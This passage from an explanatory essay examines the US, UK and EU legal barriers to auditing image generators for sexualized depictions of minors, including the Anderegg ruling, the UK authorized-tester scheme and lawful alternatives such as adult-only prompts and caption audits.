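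It is even harder to show that the default tendency increases misuse. The best evidence would come from a service that retrained its model to sexualize people less often under plain prompts but kept its access rules and filters the same. If sexual requests or reports of illegal images then fell more than they did at similar services, the change in the model would be the likely reason. The Grok episode can't provide this evidence. Use of the image feature rose sharply after a new editing option arrived in late December, and X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on January 14. Those restrictions changed who could make images and which edits Grok would carry out, so a later fall in the count would be weak evidence of how the model responds to plain prompts.

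## Legal limits on measuring the problem

An auditor who tests a text-to-image model with prompts naming minors may create an illegal image if the model returns a sexualized output. This risk is probably a major reason why nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 audit.

Many of the pictures a classifier flags would be legal, since some are merely suggestive. But an audit needs many pictures, and one illegal picture can be enough for an offense. The 2023 audit generated 2,400 pictures for ages 12 to 17. If one picture in 1,000 were illegal, the chance of at least one illegal picture in a set of that size would be 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 91%. A larger sample makes the flag rates more precise but increases the legal risk.

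An auditor's legal risk depends on the country and the act. Generating, keeping and viewing an image are separate acts, and a defense that covers one may not cover the others.

### The United States

Federal law has two overlapping sets of offenses. The first depends on section 2256 of the criminal code, which the government publishes on GovInfo. It defines child pornography as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that meets one of three conditions:

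- its production involved a real minor
- it is a digital image that is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a minor engaging in such conduct
- someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in such conduct

"Sexually explicit conduct" is much narrower than "sexualized", so a picture that is only suggestive usually falls outside the definition. However, Congress made clear in a note to the code, also on GovInfo, that one part of the definition can apply to pictures of clothed children.

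The condition about indistinguishable images has a constitutional problem. In 1996 Congress banned sexually explicit pictures of anyone who "appears to be" a minor, even if no child was involved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*, the Supreme Court struck down the part of the ban that covered pictures made without actual minors in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002). The government had argued that such pictures encourage abusers, but the Court found the link to actual abuse too indirect.

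Congress adopted the "indistinguishable" wording the following year. The law also lets defendants avoid most child pornography charges by proving that no actual minor was involved in production, unless the picture shows an identifiable child. It is unclear how this defense applies to images from a generator trained on photographs of real children.

Prosecutors can instead use obscenity law, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene material. Section 1466A, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1466A*, covers producing, distributing, receiving and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and the minor doesn't have to exist. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 test, a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Counting an image in a study probably doesn't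 give it scientific value, because the test concerns the work itself.

Neither set of offenses appears to have an exemption for research or model testing. The closest provision in section 1466A is a defense for someone who possessed fewer than three such pictures and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This suits someone who comes across a picture by accident, but it doesn't help an auditor who generates hundreds, and it doesn't cover production.

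#### The Anderegg ruling

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (August 2026), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit distinguished possessing obscene AI-generated images from generating them. Anderegg faced charges of producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children that he had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, and of sending such material to a minor. The trial court dismissed only the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 decision that protects the possession of obscene material at home.

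The appeals court agreed because it considered itself bound by *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*, according to the summary in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The ruling doesn't extend to images of real children, because a 1990 Supreme Court decision allows states to ban possession of such images, even at home.

The ruling does little for researchers. It protects keeping pictures at home, not in a university laboratory. The production charge also survived, and every audit of this kind starts by generating images. The ruling doesn't bind federal courts outside Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

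Even this limited protection may not last. One of the judges called for more guidance from the Supreme Court (Mealey's, *7th Circuit*, 2026). Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) also argues that the Court needs to clarify the law for generated images.

### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however someone made them. Parliament added this category in 1994. Making, distributing or showing an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is an offense, and a 1988 law makes possessing one an offense too. Vicky Lankester, a lawyer interviewed for Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, explains that the law applies whether or not the picture shows an actual child.

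A 2009 law covers some images that don't look like photographs. Daniel Jackson, another lawyer in the same article, says it may be unclear which offense applies to pictures that are highly realistic but still recognizably artificial. Some output from older generators such as VQGAN-CLIP could fall into this category.

Britain also has a lower threshold for pseudo-photographs than the United States. The picture has to be "indecent", which the 1978 Act doesn't define, so a jury decides by ordinary standards. A suggestive picture that falls short of "sexually explicit conduct" could still be indecent. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) points out that Britain also has no equivalent of the constitutional right in the Anderegg case.

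British law has a defense to possession for people with a "legitimate reason". In Atkins v. Director of Public Prosecutions (2000), the court accepted that research could qualify if a genuine researcher had no alternative to possessing the material. But this defense doesn't cover making an image. The defenses for making one are mainly for criminal investigations and the security services, so a scholar who studies existing images may have more legal protection than an auditor who creates new ones.

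The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that making an image has to be deliberate, and that the person must know that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. An auditor who had no reason to expect such pictures could therefore argue that any illegal picture was an accident. That argument would be weaker if the auditor had read the 2023 audit, so evidence that a generator has the problem makes it legally riskier to test the same generator again.

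#### A new offense for AI tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalizes making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A tool can be a program, data or a service. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offense targets people who optimize models for this purpose and will not criminalize AI developers.

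An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion should therefore fall outside the new offense. The legal problem for an audit with plain prompts is the pictures it generates, not the model. A researcher comparing ordinary models with ones optimized for abuse would face legal problems over both the pictures and the models. The offense was still not in force in late August 2026.

#### Authorized testers

As a partial solution, the government proposed in November 2025 to authorize certain testers and give them a legal defense. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, argued in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers can't tell when their safeguards fail, because companies are either "legally blocked" from testing whether a model can produce CSAM or face serious legal risk if they try.

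The bill already contained a power to authorize tests for CSAM. The amendments extended this power to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children. In its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

Sections 111 and 112 of the Act have been in force since June 29, 2026, but they don't yet seem to protect anyone. They only allow a minister to create the defenses through regulations, and no such regulations appear to have been published. The minister must then authorize each tester, and may charge fees and set conditions. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police forces, also warns that other parts of the Act depend on further regulations.

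The power covers tests of whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material. A tester could answer that question with a single successful prompt, without comparing outputs for girls and boys. A matched-prompt audit would probably be covered too if it looked for illegal pictures, but the Act doesn't require one.

Ministers can create a defense for a list of offenses that includes making and possessing pseudo-photographs and the new tool offense. The list omits another offense in the same Act, which concerns pornographic images that appear to show a real person under 16 in sexual activity. The omission may matter little, because ministers can extend the list and the omitted offense has its own defense for people with a legitimate reason. That offense wasn't in force in late August either.

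### The European Union

From December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that generate sexual content. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, *AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes two prohibitions, one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and one on systems that generate CSAM. Both cover selling, putting into service and using such systems.

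Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person. Audits with plain prompts usually produce images of people who don't exist, so the ban on generating CSAM is more relevant. According to Lynx Legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, providers may not market a system without appropriate technical safeguards, and the ban also applies to organizations that use prohibited systems.

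The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system's release. This helps developers more than outside auditors, who usually test systems already on the market. An auditor may also not know beforehand whether a system lacks adequate safeguards, since finding out could be the purpose of the test. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that a draft by EU governments allowed "limited lawful exceptions", but an exception for the police, for example, wouldn't necessarily help a university.

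The AI Act regulates AI systems, but each member state's criminal law determines whether the pictures are illegal. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse let member states decide whether to punish people who make and keep realistic artificial images solely for private use. A research team with members in several countries would therefore need legal advice in each one. The AI Act's exemption for testing before release doesn't protect developers from these laws.

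### Counting by machine without looking

Wolfe and colleagues used a classifier to do the counting for ages 12 to 17. This spares researchers from seeing disturbing images, but it addresses only one of the three acts. The table compares US federal law with British law.

| Act | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | A crime if the picture is obscene | A crime if the picture is indecent, with no general research defense |
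| Keeping | A crime if the picture is obscene, but the Anderegg ruling protects keeping wholly artificial images at home | A crime, with a defense for a legitimate reason |
| Viewing | A crime to access child pornography intending to view it | Opening a file can count as making a copy |

An auditor could delete each picture as soon as the classifier has scored it. This would reduce the risk from keeping the pictures, but the auditor would still have generated them.

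Stopping before the picture is finished wouldn't clearly help either. Stable Diffusion works on compressed data and turns it into a visible picture only at the end, so a program could in principle classify that data before the picture exists. But section 1466A also covers stored data that a computer can convert into an image, and British law on indecent photographs has a similar rule.

Not looking at the images can also be a weak defense. Under the new British offense concerning images of people who appear to be under 16, defendants can defend themselves by proving both that they had not seen the image and that they had no reason to suspect what it showed. An auditor whose classifier has flagged a picture as pornographic has a reason to suspect, so the labels needed for the count undermine this defense.

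Counting by machine also weakens the evidence, because nobody can check the classifier's labels. An auditor could validate the classifier on pictures of adults, but its error rates may differ for children.

### Prompts that state an adult age

Stating an adult age in the prompt greatly reduces the legal risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the picture is lawful. A film producer can show that a young-looking actor is 25, but a generated person has no date of birth, so courts have to judge age mainly by appearance.

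Under British law, a pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if the person has some adult features. Under American law, a picture is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would think it shows an actual minor. A stated age of 18 is a poor safeguard under these tests, because viewers of one set of pictures with that stated age estimated the person's age at 15.9 on average.

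A hypothetical example shows how stating a higher age in prompts could reduce the number of illegal pictures an audit produces. Suppose an auditor generates 1,000 pictures, each of a person with a stated age of 18. If viewers would take 20% of the people for minors, and 1% of the pictures of these apparent minors are sexual enough to be illegal, the expected number of illegal pictures is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 2. If the stated age is 40 and only 0.5% of the people look like minors, the expected number falls to 0.05, or an average of one illegal picture in every 20 audits.

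The prompt could affect how a court sees the image. For the British offense about people who appear to be under 16, a reasonable viewer considers information associated with the image, which might include a prompt saved in the same file. If so, a stated age of 40 could help an auditor, and a stated age of 15 could count against one even if the person pictured looks adult. This rule applies only to explicit pornography, so it would seldom matter for plain prompts.

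### Lawful substitutes

Researchers can use adult-only prompts to measure the gap between women and men with the same design as the 2023 audit. The results can't show how much wider or narrower the gap is for children. Adult-only prompts also don't test safeguards that apply only to minors, such as a service's refusal to draw them.

Text encoders can be tested without images. A researcher could measure whether the encoding of "girl" is closer to a fixed set of sexual phrases than the encoding of "boy" is, and repeat the comparison at different stated ages. But the test would miss any bias that the rest of the generator adds, as seemed to happen in Wu and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Outsiders can't run the test on a commercial model whose encoder they can't access.

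**Dataset audits** can count how often "girl" and "boy" appear in the captions of sexualized images. These counts may explain where an asymmetry comes from, but guidance, filtering and later tuning can change what the model generates. The training images for Stable Diffusion XL and its successors are also undisclosed.

Dataset audits also carry legal risk. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to known child abuse images, so a researcher who downloaded the dataset's images could have ended up possessing some. Analyzing only the captions avoids this risk but doesn't measure how the images present children.

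Developers' own reports could cover commercial systems, including the refusals and withheld pictures that outsiders can't see. A company can also study requests its users have already made, without running new prompts about minors. But those requests aren't matched between girls and boys, and people who ask for pictures of girls may want different things from those who ask for pictures of boys. The company also chooses which results to publish and which classifier to use, so its figures would be more convincing if an independent body checked them.

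Authorized testing is the only one of these options that could directly measure the gap between girls and boys. Internet Watch Foundation analysts already assess illegal images, so they could also provide the human check that the 2023 audit lacked for ages below 18. Testing might still not reveal the gap, because a tester who only wants to know whether safeguards can fail doesn't need matched prompts and may keep the findings confidential to avoid helping offenders. British authorization wouldn't protect someone running the same test under American law.

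### Should more testers have legal protection?

Hanson's argument for protection is that companies can't fix failures they aren't allowed to look for. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, similarly said when she announced the scheme that it would help make AI systems "safe at the source". Some campaigners thought the government should do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

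This argument also applies to independent researchers. A scheme limited to developers and a few charities would prevent outsiders from checking a company's claims, and academics carried out the 2023 audit. The Act allows ministers to authorize any "person", so they could include universities without changing the law. In the United States, Congress would probably have to act to protect researchers from federal charges, and they could still face charges under state law.

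Few people seem to argue publicly against all protection for testers, but lawmakers and judges have shown why they are cautious. The court in Atkins worried about people using research as a pretense for possessing indecent images. The narrow American defense requires people to destroy or report what they have, which suggests that Congress did not want them to build research collections. The British government chose to authorize testers individually instead of creating a general research defense.

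Another objection is that test images can themselves cause harm. The British government argues in its factsheet that AI-made abuse images often depict real children and help to normalize abuse. Normalization is less of a concern if nobody sees the images and the tester deletes them immediately. The risk to real children is harder to dismiss, because a model may reproduce the face of a child in its training data without the tester knowing. Any files that are kept could also leak.

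Individual authorization with strict storage rules addresses most of these objections better than a general research defense would. The main drawback is that ministers decide who may investigate and on what terms. If ministers published the conditions and their reasons for rejecting applications, it would be easier to see whether they were excluding critics of the industry.

The benefit of testing prompts about minors depends on how much it would add to tests with adults. If the same change to a model can remove the gender gap for both adults and minors, an adult-only audit may be enough to make developers act. But they would still need some test involving minors to know whether the change had worked for girls. If authorized bodies test models for illegal images anyway, they could include equal numbers of matched prompts for girls and boys and publish the counts, with refusals listed separately.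 This would require some additional images, but no new kind of legal exemption.
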